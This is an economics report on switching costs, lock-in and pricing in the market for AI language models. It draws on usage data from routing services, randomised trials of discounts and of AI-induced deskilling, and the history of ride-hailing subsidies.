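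Stored context discourages switching for much shorter periods. The discount for text that a model has already processed depends on a stored copy, or cache, which a new supplier doesn't have. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared the cost of sending the same history to a DeepSeek model that had it cached and a Qwen model that did not. With 10,000 tokens of history, moving to Qwen cost 13 times as much as staying with DeepSeek. With 200,000 tokens, it cost 26 times as much.

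Qwen was the cheaper model. Without a cache, DeepSeek would have charged almost 1.8 times as much for the longest history. If Qwen's price for cached text were lower than DeepSeek's by the same proportion, a customer who switched in the middle of a conversation would need about 57 more requests to recover the cost of switching. Waiting until the task was finished would avoid that cost.

Memory that builds up over months is harder to move to a new supplier. Some suppliers store facts about a user or index a company's documents on their own servers, and a rival's model starts without them. Customers can avoid this by keeping documents and notes in their own database and sending the model only what each task requires.

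Agents also need access to other software, such as email or a sales database. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets a developer write one connector that works with any model whose maker supports the standard. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that MCP makes suppliers easier to leave, while hosted memory makes them harder to leave. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) counts MCP among the switching costs, because the customer has to configure it and set up credentials and access rules. A customer can reuse the connector with a new supplier, but still has to decide what the new agent may read and change.

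Security approval can take longer than the programming. A company's lawyers and security staff have to decide whether a supplier may handle its data. They have less to review if the company buys the rival's model through a cloud provider they have already approved. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude alongside other models. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) reports that open-weight models are more popular in highly regulated industries than elsewhere. This may be because companies can run them on their own machines.

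Employees learn which tasks they can trust an assistant with, and they have to learn this again with a new one. They have less to relearn if they keep the same application and only the model behind it changes. If they can no longer do the work without AI, changing suppliers won't help them.

Contracts can make leaving expensive even when the technical work is easy. In a committed-spending contract, the customer promises to spend a minimum amount in return for a discount. Suppose a company has promised to spend $1 million this year and has used $600,000. A rival offers to do the remaining $400,000 of work for $200,000. Accepting would cost the company an extra $200,000, because it owes its current supplier the $400,000 anyway. Once the contract ends, the same offer would save it $200,000. The company could instead commit to a cloud platform that sells several labs' models, though leaving the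 platform might have its own costs, such as fees for moving data.

Routing software removes some of these obstacles by giving developers one connection to many suppliers. OpenRouter charges a small fee for this, 5.5 percent on the credits its customers buy. Developers who use a router don't have to reconnect their software when they switch suppliers, but they still have to retest their prompts. Companies do this retesting when the saving is large enough. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

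### Models come and go, but customers may stay with the supplier

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracks the daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025. None of the three launches it covers visibly took customers from another company. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, launched in February, mainly displaced its predecessor, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, launched the same month, seemed to add to total use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caused no obvious drop in any competitor's use, though it was at first available only in a free version with tight usage limits.

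Fradkin also found multi-homing, the use of several competing suppliers at once, in all four popular applications examined. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led in two coding tools, Cline and Roo Code, with Gemini 2.5 Pro a strong second. But Cline's users choose the model themselves, so the mix of models in its total could come from thousands of programmers who each use only one.

Microsoft's records of individual firms avoid this problem. Demirer and colleagues used them to count the models each firm called through the Azure cloud service each month. In mid-2023 more than 75 percent of firms used a single model, and by mid-2025 just over half did. Among those that used several, most gave more than 90 percent of their work to one, so Demirer and colleagues think the others were mainly experiments. However, nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time were OpenAI's, so a firm that used two models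 was probably still buying from one developer. Microsoft's records also wouldn't show whether a firm used Claude through Amazon. Concentrated use doesn't prove lock-in either, since a firm can give 95 percent of its work to one model this quarter and to another the next.

Zhang and colleagues have the most detailed evidence of movement over time. On OpenRouter, a leading model version loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period. Newer versions from other companies take about four fifths of the lost share, and the same company's newer versions take between a tenth and a third, depending on how closely those versions substitute for one another.

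They then checked whether customers were changing models or whether applications built on old models were shrinking. They collected archived usage pages for 277 applications, covering April 2025 to November 2026. Inside these applications, the leading versions lost share at 5.6 percent a week, compared with 7.4 percent for the same versions across the platform. The true rate inside applications is probably higher, because the pages list only each application's ten most-used models and a declining version eventually drops off the list. Applications that relied on older versions grew slightly faster than the rest, so shrinking applications did not cause the decline.

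Developers switched faster for some tasks than others. A leading version's share of programming tokens halved in nine weeks, while its share of role-play tokens took about seven months to do so. Its share of translation tokens didn't fall measurably during the first year. Across the platform, half of the adjustment to a new model took about five and a half weeks, a delay Zhang and colleagues attribute to the work of testing and integration.

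A model version's share can fall even if its customers stay. Over the median leading version's first year, revenue on the platform grew about twelvefold, while the version's own revenue fell by only 8 percent. Much of the drop in share could therefore come from new work going to newer models while old work stayed put. A supplier that raised its price would still have that old work to charge for.

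Rapid turnover of versions does not mean equally rapid turnover of suppliers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80 percent of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025 and lost three quarters of that share within four weeks when Anthropic released its successor. Zhang and colleagues also looked at companies whose new release put them ahead of their main competitors. These companies' technical lead shrank by roughly 40 to 50 percent in a year, but their extra revenue did not measurably decline. Their customers may have been loyal, or the companies may have kept them by releasing more good models.

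Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's tokens at some point in 2025. None of the ten most-used models in December existed in February.

### Paying six times as much

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, compared open and closed models on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed models handled about 80 percent of tokens and earned 96 percent of revenue, at an average price roughly six times that of open models. Open models scored about 90 percent as high as closed models on a test of graduate-level science questions. In the first half of 2025, an open model took an average of 13 weeks to match the best closed model on that test, down from 27 weeks a year earlier.

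Alibaba's open model Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 on science and coding tests and cost 18 cents per million tokens instead of $2, yet developers used GPT-4.1 far more. After adjusting for price and test scores, Nagle and Yue found that developers used open models 63 to 88 percent less than closed ones. They calculated that moving every closed-model customer to a better and cheaper open model, where one existed, would have cut average prices on OpenRouter by about 70 percent.

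Nagle and Yue extended this saving to the whole market and arrived at $24.8 billion for 2025. That figure assumes OpenRouter's customers resemble other AI customers and test scores measure everything a buyer needs. It also uses list prices, which overstate the price of closed models wherever customers get discounts for cached text. Nagle and Yue suggest that switching costs, trust in a brand, lack of information and reluctance to use foreign models may explain the gap, but they can't separate these causes with their data.

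Low prices alone don't attract customers. *State of AI* notes that one of Alibaba's older models was little used even at about 5 cents per million tokens, while customers paid about $35 per million for GPT-5 Pro for specialized work.

### Lock-in or better models?

A model that costs six times as much per attempt can still be cheaper to use if it fails less often. Suppose an open model charges $1 to attempt a programming task and fails 10 percent of the time, while a closed one charges $6 and fails 4 percent of the time. If each failure takes $100 of an engineer's time to repair, the open model costs $11 per task on average and the closed one $10. If a repair costs only $10, the open model costs $2 and the closed one $6.40. The closed model is cheaper whenever a repair costs more than about $83.

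Interconnects (2026), a newsletter on AI research, describes coding agents as the first large market in which customers keep paying a substantial premium for better models. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers used the most capable models on average and translators the least capable. If switching costs alone explained the premium, it shouldn't depend so much on how difficult the work is. But this evidence isn't conclusive, because programming tools may also be harder to move to another supplier.

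A better test would compare new customers with existing ones. A developer starting a project has no prompts to rewrite or connectors to replace. If new projects choose expensive closed models as often as established ones do, switching costs can't explain much of the premium. Nagle and Yue's data show usage by model but not by customer, so they don't allow this comparison. The pages for individual applications that Zhang and colleagues collected might.

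A price rise on an unchanged model would help show whether customers stay for its quality or because they are locked in. Customers who value its quality would compare the new price with the alternatives, however long they had used the model. Under lock-in, existing customers would mostly stay while new ones went elsewhere. Researchers could also compare the reactions of customers who use standard connectors and those whose connectors work with only one supplier, although companies that expect to switch may choose standard connectors in the first place.

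Customers can run the simplest test themselves by giving their current model and a cheaper one the same sample of real work, judging the results without knowing which model produced them, and counting the cost of fixing errors as well as the cost of tokens. If the cheaper model wins and the customer still stays with the current one, switching costs or brand preference must be the reason.

The evidence suggests that quality drives movement between model versions. Zhang and colleagues found that a model one standard deviation more capable than another from the same developer had about fifteen times the other's share of use. Their predictions of how fast models would lose share in each of twelve kinds of work were also nearly right on average, using only the importance of capability in that work and the speed at which rivals improved. Customers who couldn't leave wouldn't respond to better models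 this way.

Zhang and colleagues also adjusted for each developer's general popularity, which Nagle and Yue did not do in their main comparison. After this adjustment, open-weight models had no reliable disadvantage, though the estimate is imprecise. Buyers may therefore have avoided certain developers rather than open-weight models in general. A buyer might distrust a little-known company, refuse to use a Chinese model, or already have good tools for Claude. Only the last is a switching cost.

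### Customers who chose an easy exit

OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes switching easy, and Zhang and colleagues describe them as the buyers most sensitive to price and capability. Large companies with negotiated contracts are mostly missing from the data.

This probably makes models seem to lose customers faster than they do among large companies, which Zhang and colleagues expect to move more slowly. But Nagle and Yue argue that it makes their estimate of unused open models too low, because companies that need months to switch are probably even more likely to pay for closed models than developers who can switch in seconds. Their data also leave out companies that run open models on their own computers, which would raise that estimate.

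These data don't cover ordinary chat users, so they contain almost no evidence on whether someone with two years of saved conversations would leave ChatGPT over a higher fee. A model version's share of chat use would also be a poor measure of switching between suppliers. When a company changes the default model in its app, almost all users move at once without choosing to, so the old version's share can collapse even if the supplier loses no users.

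### Surveys and spending records

Many estimates of corporate AI spending come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter. In 2025 it estimated, from a survey of technical leaders at 150 companies, that businesses' annual spending on AI through APIs had risen from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about six months. Nagle and Yue used Menlo's survey to scale up their savings estimate. But spending totals don't show how many of those companies could change supplier, and Menlo benefits if Anthropic appears to have loyal customers.

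Academic studies can have similar ties. Two of Demirer's collaborators were employed by Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, and Fradkin was also affiliated with Amazon, which has invested $8 billion in Anthropic. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software. These ties don't make the results wrong. Others can check OpenRouter's figures because they are public, but nobody outside Microsoft can check the Azure records.

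The cloud company Vercel publishes monthly figures from its own routing service. In the May 2026 data, the smallest applications mostly used one model, while most of those with over a million requests used 11 or more (Vercel, 2026). This fits with heavy users recovering the cost of retesting sooner. It also means that a supplier could raise prices for small customers with less risk of losing them, even though large customers account for most of the spending.

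Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and the report that followed show that open models gained quickly. The table's last column is calculated from open models' shares of tokens and spending.

| 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Average closed price divided by average open price |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% | at least 3 |
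| June | 29% | under 4% | almost 10 or more |
| July | 36% | nearly 9% | about 6 |

DeepSeek handled under 1 percent of the tokens on Vercel's service in April but ranked second to Anthropic in July. According to Vercel, it gained most of the share that Google lost, mainly in personal assistants, where Google's share fell by more than half in a month. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that open models handled 62 percent of all tokens on the service by August 22. But in June, only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers were running any open model in production. The token totals reflect the choices of a few heavy users and are a poor guide to what the typical company does.

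Use on OpenRouter shifted in the same direction. In *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, Asplund (2026) writes that Chinese open models grew from a small fraction of use to more than half between March and mid-2026, while total volume nearly tripled. The 80 percent share that Nagle and Yue found for closed models is therefore out of date. Use of closed models may still have grown. If total use rose from 100 to 300 units while their share fell from 90 to 50 percent, their use would have grown from 90 to 150 units.

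Individual companies more often describe moving part of their AI work to another model than leaving a supplier entirely. AT&T runs about 40 percent of its AI work on open models and wants to reach 70 percent within a year, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese article that retells a *Financial Times* report. AT&T uses 45 billion tokens a day, so even a small saving per token is worth the work of moving. In January, Tinder expected to spend about $1 million on AI in 2026, but by July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year, and it has begun to send some of its users' requests to open models.

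Smaller steps seem to be more common. An executive at the software company SmartBear, interviewed by Kulp, was still testing whether open models would save money. The chief AI engineer at the consulting firm PwC said this was one of the main topics clients raised, but that he did not yet see them using open models at scale. Such interviews can't show how many companies have switched, but they fit Vercel's figure of one in eight.

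### How far open models limit prices

The most a supplier can charge is the price of the best alternative, plus what its model's better quality is worth to the customer, plus the cost of switching. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which an open model costs $1 per task. Spreading the $40,000 cost of retesting over 80,000 tasks adds a switching cost of 50 cents per task.

| Task | Failures, open and closed | Cost of a failure | Value of better quality | Highest price for the closed model |
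|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 10% and 4% | $5 | $0.30 | $1.80 |
| Difficult programming | 10% and 4% | $100 | $6.00 | $7.50 |
| The same, after the open model improves | 6% and 4% | $100 | $2.00 | $3.50 |

Cheap open models limit prices more tightly for routine work than for difficult work, and the limit falls as they improve. By September 2026 the best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, scored 57 on a widely used index of test scores, compared with 61 for the best closed model, according to NeuronFeed's summary of a Mozilla report. Tinder's technology chief said that the leading closed models were already good enough for about 90 percent of the company's tasks. Once open models reach that level, Tinder will have little reason to pay extra for most of its work.

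Business customers already describe such a limit. Speakers at a conference in San Francisco said that open models and cheaper releases from OpenAI and Anthropic were helping them control costs, according to The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*. Suppliers seem to respond to competition mainly by charging less for new models. They rarely cut the prices of existing ones, so a customer who never switches models may not benefit.

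The price limit depends on open models staying cheap. DeepSeek raised the price of V4 Flash in August, a month after it became the most-used model on Vercel's service, but competing hosts keep DeepSeek from charging much more than they do. If some hosts are selling at a loss, as PitchBook believes, the limit will rise when their lenders stop covering the losses. It would then settle near the cost of serving an open model, which is still far below Anthropic's price for Opus.

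New models matter more in the long run, because today's open models will fall behind if their makers stop publishing better ones. Interconnects also expects the leading labs to delay API access to their best models and concentrate on more profitable uses. Developers would then have to use a lab's own coding agent to get its best model, and routing software could no longer swap in a rival's model.

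## Randomised trials: what remains when a discount or a tool is taken away

When GitHub switched Copilot to metered billing, it was also giving business customers extra credit, so nobody outside the company could isolate the effect of the price. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning a discount or a tool by chance. If the groups later differ by more than luck would explain, the discount or the tool is probably the cause. Trials of AI prices are scarce, and the best evidence on what happens after a discount comes from studies of bed nets in Kenya and a mail-order catalogue. Researchers have more often taken AI away from people to see how well they work without it.

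### Bed nets in Kenya

Aid workers have long worried that people who get a product cheaply will refuse to pay more for it later because they come to see the low price as fair, an effect economists call anchoring. But a cheap first purchase may also teach people that the product is better than they thought. Dupas (2014), in *Short-Run Subsidies and Long-Run Adoption of New Health Products*, tested which effect was stronger for a new antimalarial net that was sturdier and more comfortable than those sold locally.

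In 2007, 1,120 households in six areas of western Kenya received vouchers for the net at randomly assigned prices, from nothing to $3.80. The top price was about two days' pay for a casual farm worker. Only 7 percent bought at that price, while 98 percent took the net when it was free. A year later, Dupas offered another net to the 599 households in four of the areas, all at $2.30. Of the households first offered a price above about $0.75, 13.7 percent bought the second net. Households first offered a lower price, or a free net, were 6.8 percentage points more likely to buy it.

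The standard error is 4 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −1 to +15 points. The trial is therefore better evidence that a low initial price did little harm than that it helped. Dupas also fitted a model of households' choices to data from both years and found a large learning effect and no sign of anchoring. In a survey, 90 percent of those who had bought the first net said it was better than others they had owned.

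Nets of this kind last four or five years, so households that already had one were deciding whether to buy a spare. AI subscribers have to renew the same service every month, so the trial was a harder test of lasting demand than a subscription would be. It was an easier test in another respect, because the later price was still subsidized. The $3.80 price included a 40 percent subsidy, which implies a full price of about $6.40, and $2.30 covered little more than a third of that.

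Most households didn't buy the net again, even after a good experience with it. About 73 in 100 had taken one at the heavily subsidized prices, but only about 20 in 100 bought one at $2.30 a year later. About 14 of those 20 would probably have bought one without the earlier subsidy.

A discount can also teach people that a product isn't worth buying. Dupas discusses an earlier Kenyan study by Michael Kremer and Edward Miguel, in which introducing a small fee for a previously free school deworming programme cut coverage from 75 to 19 percent. Dupas suggests that families had learned the treatment was worth less to them than it cost, though critics of free distribution might blame a sense of entitlement. The study can't show which explanation is right because it had no comparison group that had never received free treatment. Similarly, a company that drops its AI tools when the price rises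 might have become used to the low price, or might have learned that the tools didn't help much.

People who get a product for free may still want it. Cohen and Dupas (2010), in *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, randomly set the price of bed nets at 16 Kenyan prenatal clinics between nothing and $0.60. Uptake was 60 percentage points lower at $0.60 than when the nets were free, yet women who got a free net were no less likely to use it than women who paid. Few women bought at the higher prices, so the comparison of use is imprecise. Cohen and Dupas suspect that many of the women who didn't buy were short of cash, which is less likely to explain why someone in a rich country won't pay for ChatGPT. They didn't later offer the same women nets at a higher price, so their trial shows how much a small fee reduces uptake but not whether free use leads to paid use.

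### New customers and old ones

Anchoring may depend on whether the buyer already knows the ordinary price. In *Long-Run Effects of Promotion Depth on New Versus Established Customers*, Anderson and Simester (2004) ran three trials with a catalogue company that sold durable goods similar to books or software. Randomly chosen households received a catalogue with some items at about 60 percent off, while others received the same catalogue with those items at roughly a third off. Everyone who ordered then received identical catalogues for about two years.

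| Customers | Later items per buyer after the smaller discount | Later items per buyer after the deep discount | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 7.67 | 6.89 | −10% |
| New, first trial | 1.59 | 1.82 | +14% |
| New, second trial | 0.99 | 1.33 | +34% |

The increase in the first trial with new customers was only marginally significant, which is why Anderson and Simester ran another.

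These figures include only people who ordered, and the discount affected who did. Among established customers, those who responded to the deep discount had placed fewer orders in the past (4.66 on average, against 5.58), so they would probably have bought less later anyway. They had also stocked up, and their total purchases, including those from the test catalogue, were about the same as the other group's. Customers can't stock up on chatbot answers, so a discount might do less harm to later AI sales than it did here. But the customers who responded to the deep discount also chose cheaper items afterwards and spent 20 percent less in later catalogues, $585 each against $734.

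For new customers, counting later sales per household mailed recovers the random comparison. The company had rented the addresses and had to delete those of households that didn't order, so its later sales to the test households came from the buyers. Per 1,000 households mailed, the deep discount led to 6.9 items sold later instead of 3.2 in one trial, and 5.3 instead of 2.3 in the other. Later sales more than doubled mainly because the discount brought in more customers.

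Some studies that did not randomise discounts find, by contrast, that customers who joined on a bigger discount were worth less to the company later. It is hard to tell from these studies whether the discount made customers less valuable or attracted customers who would have been worth less anyway.

OpenAI's free year in India resembles the trials with new customers, while GitHub's extra credits for businesses resemble the trial with established ones. If AI buyers behave like catalogue buyers, temporary offers are riskier when made to existing customers than to new ones. However, the catalogue company held sales routinely, so its customers never had to adjust to having no discounts.

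### Putting a price on AI help

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a trial of AI prices. In it, 124 American graduates used logical clues to put six objects in order. In the middle part of the session, one group could buy hints out of a bonus for 0.1 points (1.5 cents) each, another paid 0.18 points (2.7 cents), and a third got no hints. Each hint came from a simulated AI and revealed the correct position of one object.

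The group with cheaper hints asked for 6.67 hints on average, and the other group asked for 3.33. This would imply a price elasticity of about 1.2, but the difference passed only a lenient statistical test, and the data are also compatible with no response to price.

Everyone then solved puzzles without help. The number of objects placed correctly per minute had risen since the start by 1.95 among people who never had hints, 1.66 among those who had paid more for them, and 1.32 among those who had paid less. The difference between the first and last figures is again weak evidence. All three groups were equally accurate at the end, but those who had had cheap hints took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for those who had had expensive hints. A statistical model linked learning to how long people worked alone before asking for help, but not to how often they asked.

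This is the only trial described here that links a low price to both heavier use and weaker skills, so it matters for the argument that cheap AI creates dependence. But it lasted about an hour, and Wu and colleagues removed the hints instead of raising their price.

Other experiments have studied AI prices without changing them over time. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) showed people an imaginary ChatGPT page with a free version, one with advertisements and one at $20 a month. *PRISM-X* (2026) asked people the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI assistants. Those who bid at least the cost price got access at that price, so it was in their interest to answer honestly. But they bid after a few conversations, before they could have come to rely on any assistant.

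### People who lose the tool

A customer who can no longer do a task without AI will pay more to keep the AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes the largest school trial of this problem, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025). About 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Students with the chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems but 17 percent worse on a later exam without it. Another group, whose chatbot used the same model but was instructed to give hints instead of answers, did 127 percent better in practice and had no detectable loss on the exam.

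Even a few minutes of AI help can leave people performing worse once it is taken away. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three trials with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The sidebar then disappeared without warning for the last three problems. People who had used it solved 57 percent of these, compared with 74 percent for the control group, and they skipped more of them.

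That gap is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the practice problems. This removed 43 of 163 people in the control group but only 6 of 191 in the AI group, who could get answers from the sidebar. The AI group therefore kept more people who were bad at fractions. The next trial screened everyone beforehand with a test that allowed no AI. The gap shrank to 71 against 77 percent, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. Participants earned the same whether their answers were right or wrong, so some may have lost interest when the work became harder.

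Adults who already have related skills can also learn less when they use AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks using a software library they had never used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. This half scored about 4 points lower on a 27-point quiz straight afterwards and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Seven people who asked the assistant only about concepts averaged 65 percent on the quiz, while four who let it write everything averaged 39 percent. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so stronger learners may have been more likely to ask about concepts.

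Shen and Tamkin had to abandon their original pool of participants because too many people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In one pilot study, 35 percent of that group did so, and in another, about a quarter did even after explicit warnings. These were workers on an online platform who may have wanted to finish quickly, so this doesn't show that they were unable to do the work without AI. But an employer that cancelled its AI subscriptions might meet the same resistance.

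Losses can last for weeks, and some trials find gains. Fan reports that in a 2025 trial by André Barcaui, 120 students took a surprise test 45 days after studying, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower. In a 2026 trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, access to an assistant raised scores on a supervised test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain was still there a week later. The gains lasted for people who had used the assistant to explain things but not for those who had used it to write text. Fan concludes that the evidence doesn't support a claim in either direction about the whole population.

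Nearly all these trials measure skills that people failed to gain. An hour-long experiment can't test whether trained staff who stop practising lose skills they already have, or whether a company that replaces its trainees with AI will have nobody to take over when its experienced staff leave.

### Doctors after AI

Studies of endoscopists, who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel, provide the closest evidence on the loss of established skills, though neither of the two main studies was randomised. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) at four Polish centres that had begun using software to highlight suspicious spots. The researchers compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors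 found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations before and 22.4 percent after. The patients and the season may have differed between the two periods.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used similar software. The six experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 percent of examinations before using the software and 27.2 percent after they stopped, which is not a significant change. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the software, but after they stopped, their gain was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

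The two results are less contradictory than they look, because a fall of around 15 to 20 percent in the odds of finding a growth would fit both. After adjustment, the odds fell by 31 percent in Poland, with a plausible range of 11 to 47 percent. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the estimated fall was 7 percent, with a range from a 24 percent fall to a 12 percent rise. The Polish doctors also still had the software for some examinations, so they may have grown used to relying on it, while the Norwegians had given it up and had time to readjust.

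### Dependence on AI and lock-in to a supplier

An endoscopist who could no longer find growths unaided would need detection software, but could buy it from any company that makes it. Losing a skill therefore makes people dependent on a kind of tool without locking them in to one seller. Dependence and lock-in affect prices differently.

Suppose an accounting firm pays $10 in AI fees for each report. Its staff could write a report by hand for $40, and moving to another AI supplier would add $5 per report. If the staff get out of practice, writing a report by hand takes longer and costs $60.

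| Accounting firm | Cost of a report by hand | Rival's price plus switching cost | Most that one supplier can charge | Most that all suppliers could charge if they raised prices together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff still in practice | $40 | $15 | $15 | $40 |
| Staff out of practice | $60 | $15 | $15 | $60 |
| Staff out of practice, only one supplier left | $60 | No rival | $60 | $60 |

As long as a rival offers the same service at $10, the staff's loss of skill gives the current supplier no extra power over the firm. The most the suppliers could charge together has risen by $20, but none of them can collect that extra $20 alone. This weakens the theory that AI companies price low to get people hooked. A company whose discounts made customers dependent on AI in general would create demand that its competitors could serve just as well. It would gain more by making its own product hard to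 leave.

Dependence matters when every supplier's price rises for the same reason, such as more expensive chips or investors who stop covering losses. If the price of AI rose to $50 a report, the firm in the example would go back to writing by hand for $40 if its staff were still in practice, and would pay the $50 if they were not. It would then look like a satisfied customer, but it would be paying $10 more per report than if its staff had kept their skills.

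A small survey shows how differently customers can react when one company raises its price and when all of them do. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25 percent. Thirty would keep their plan, 15 would choose a cheaper one, 14 would switch to a competitor and 10 would stop using AI tools, so OpenAI would lose 24 of the 69. If every company raised its price by 25 percent, the 14 could not avoid the increase by switching, and the industry would lose between 10 and 24. The survey measured intentions rather than behaviour, and with so few respondents the share who would give up AI could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 25 percent.

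### The trial nobody has run

No published trial appears to have followed companies that paid discounted AI prices for years and then had to pay the full cost. Researchers could adapt Dupas's design to do this. They would randomly assign 400 companies to a discounted or full-cost price, charge them all the full cost after two years, and then compare how much AI each group bought. They would also have to compare how well each group's staff did the same work without AI. If the discounted group bought more AI and its staff still worked well unaided, those companies had probably learned what AI was worth to them, whereas worse work by their staff would probably mean that the discount had made them dependent.

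AI suppliers have enough business customers to run such a trial, but they would struggle to keep the full-cost group paying full cost. A company charged $10 for AI in the trial could switch to a rival still selling it for $6. Dupas could set the price because households had no other way to buy the net.

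## Ride-hailing and delivery: what happened when subsidies ended

Ride-hailing and food-delivery companies have already withdrawn discounts from hundreds of millions of people. The effect of price is hard to isolate because the companies didn't assign the discounts at random and, in the United States, the pandemic struck shortly before fares rose. But unlike the trials, these markets had years of subsidy followed by years with much less.

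### Who paid for cheap rides

Uber subsidised both riders and drivers. It gave riders low fares and promotions, and it paid drivers bonuses on top of their share of the fare. Suppose a rider pays $10 and the driver's share is $7.50, but drivers won't work for less than $11.50. If Uber adds a $4 bonus, it pays out $1.50 more than it takes in, before insurance, card fees and staff. In some markets, drivers at times received at least as much as riders paid. Lyft and other rivals also offered discounts and bonuses, so a company that stopped alone risked losing both riders and drivers.

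The end of a subsidy is hard for riders to see when the money went to drivers as bonuses. If Uber drops a $4 driver bonus on a $10 ride, the fare stays at $10, and the rider notices only a longer wait because fewer drivers are working.

Sevilla and colleagues put Uber's accumulated deficit at $32.5 billion over 14 years of losses, before its first profitable year in 2023. Horan (2023), a transport consultant and persistent critic of the company, counted more than $33 billion in losses from its continuing operations. Neither figure measures the discounts alone. Uber also spent heavily on projects such as self-driving cars, and its $9.1 billion net loss for 2022 included a $7.0 billion fall in the value of its stakes in other companies. According to Fast Company, such stakes also gave Uber a profit in 2018 and helped it again in 2023.

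Operating results exclude these stakes. Uber had operating losses of $4.9 billion in 2020, $3.8 billion in 2021 and $1.8 billion in 2022, then an operating profit of $1.1 billion in 2023, according to City AM's *Uber reports first ever full-year operating profit*. At $1.1 billion a year, earning back the deficit would take about 30 years. Operating profit rose to $2.8 billion in 2024, but earning back the deficit at that rate would still be slow.

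Uber's rides business was profitable much earlier by a narrower measure. In the last quarter of 2019, Uber reported a $742 million profit on rides before interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs, although the whole company lost $1.1 billion. Horan objects that such measures leave out real expenses such as legal costs and regulatory settlements.

### Fares, and Uber's share of them

Chicago requires ride-hailing companies to disclose their trips, so it has one of the best public records of fares. *Some questions about Uber's “upfront” pricing* (2024) analyzed trips from the first Thursday of every other month from 2019 to August 2024. The average fare was $11.40 until the beginning of 2021 and $17.50 afterwards. Trips became only slightly longer, from 5.9 to 6.3 miles, so the fare per mile rose from $1.93 to $2.78, or 44 percent. Consumer prices rose by about 14 percent between the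 two periods, so the fare per mile rose by about a quarter in real terms.

Nationally, rides cost 92 percent more in July 2021 than in January 2018, and most of the increase came in the last year and a half of that period, according to data cited in Popular Science's *Why your Uber and Lyft rides keep getting more expensive*. *Uber and Lyft Got Pricier Last Year* (Shibu, 2026) reports that the average fare rose another 9.6 percent in 2025, to $23.66, and that prices rose faster than drivers' earnings.

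Uber's share of fares is harder to track. The company reported that its share of ride fares rose by more than two percentage points in the year to late 2019. Its revenue rose from 19 percent of customer spending in 2021 to 28 percent in 2022, but most of the increase came from buying a freight company and from changes in how it recorded revenue in Britain and elsewhere. Without those, the 2022 figure would have been about 20 percent.

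Drivers' pay is better evidence that part of the money came from them. WHYY's *Lyft and Uber prices are high* reports that Uber had stopped paying drivers a percentage of the fare, so when high demand doubled a fare from $50 to $100, the driver's pay did not double. Fortune (2023) attributes part of Uber's profit in late 2022 to a large cut in driver bonuses. Len Sherman of Columbia Business School found that drivers' pay had stayed roughly flat over four years of steep fare increases, according to Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation*.

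Uber also stopped charging by time and distance and began using an algorithm to quote a price for each trip, without revealing the factors behind it. *Some questions about Uber's “upfront” pricing* measures this change by how far actual fares differed from the best-fitting time-and-distance formula. The typical gap grew from about $3.60 to $8.50 while average fares rose, and the largest mark-ups were in central Chicago and at the two airports. The essay concludes that the algorithm let Uber charge more. That is plausible, but a driver shortage in 2021 would also have raised fares and made them more erratic.

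### What riders would pay for a few minutes

The best-known estimate of demand for Uber comes from the subsidised years. *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* (Cohen, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) uses data on about 48 million times someone opened the app for an UberX ride in Chicago, Los Angeles, New York or San Francisco in the first half of 2015. Two of the five researchers worked for Uber.

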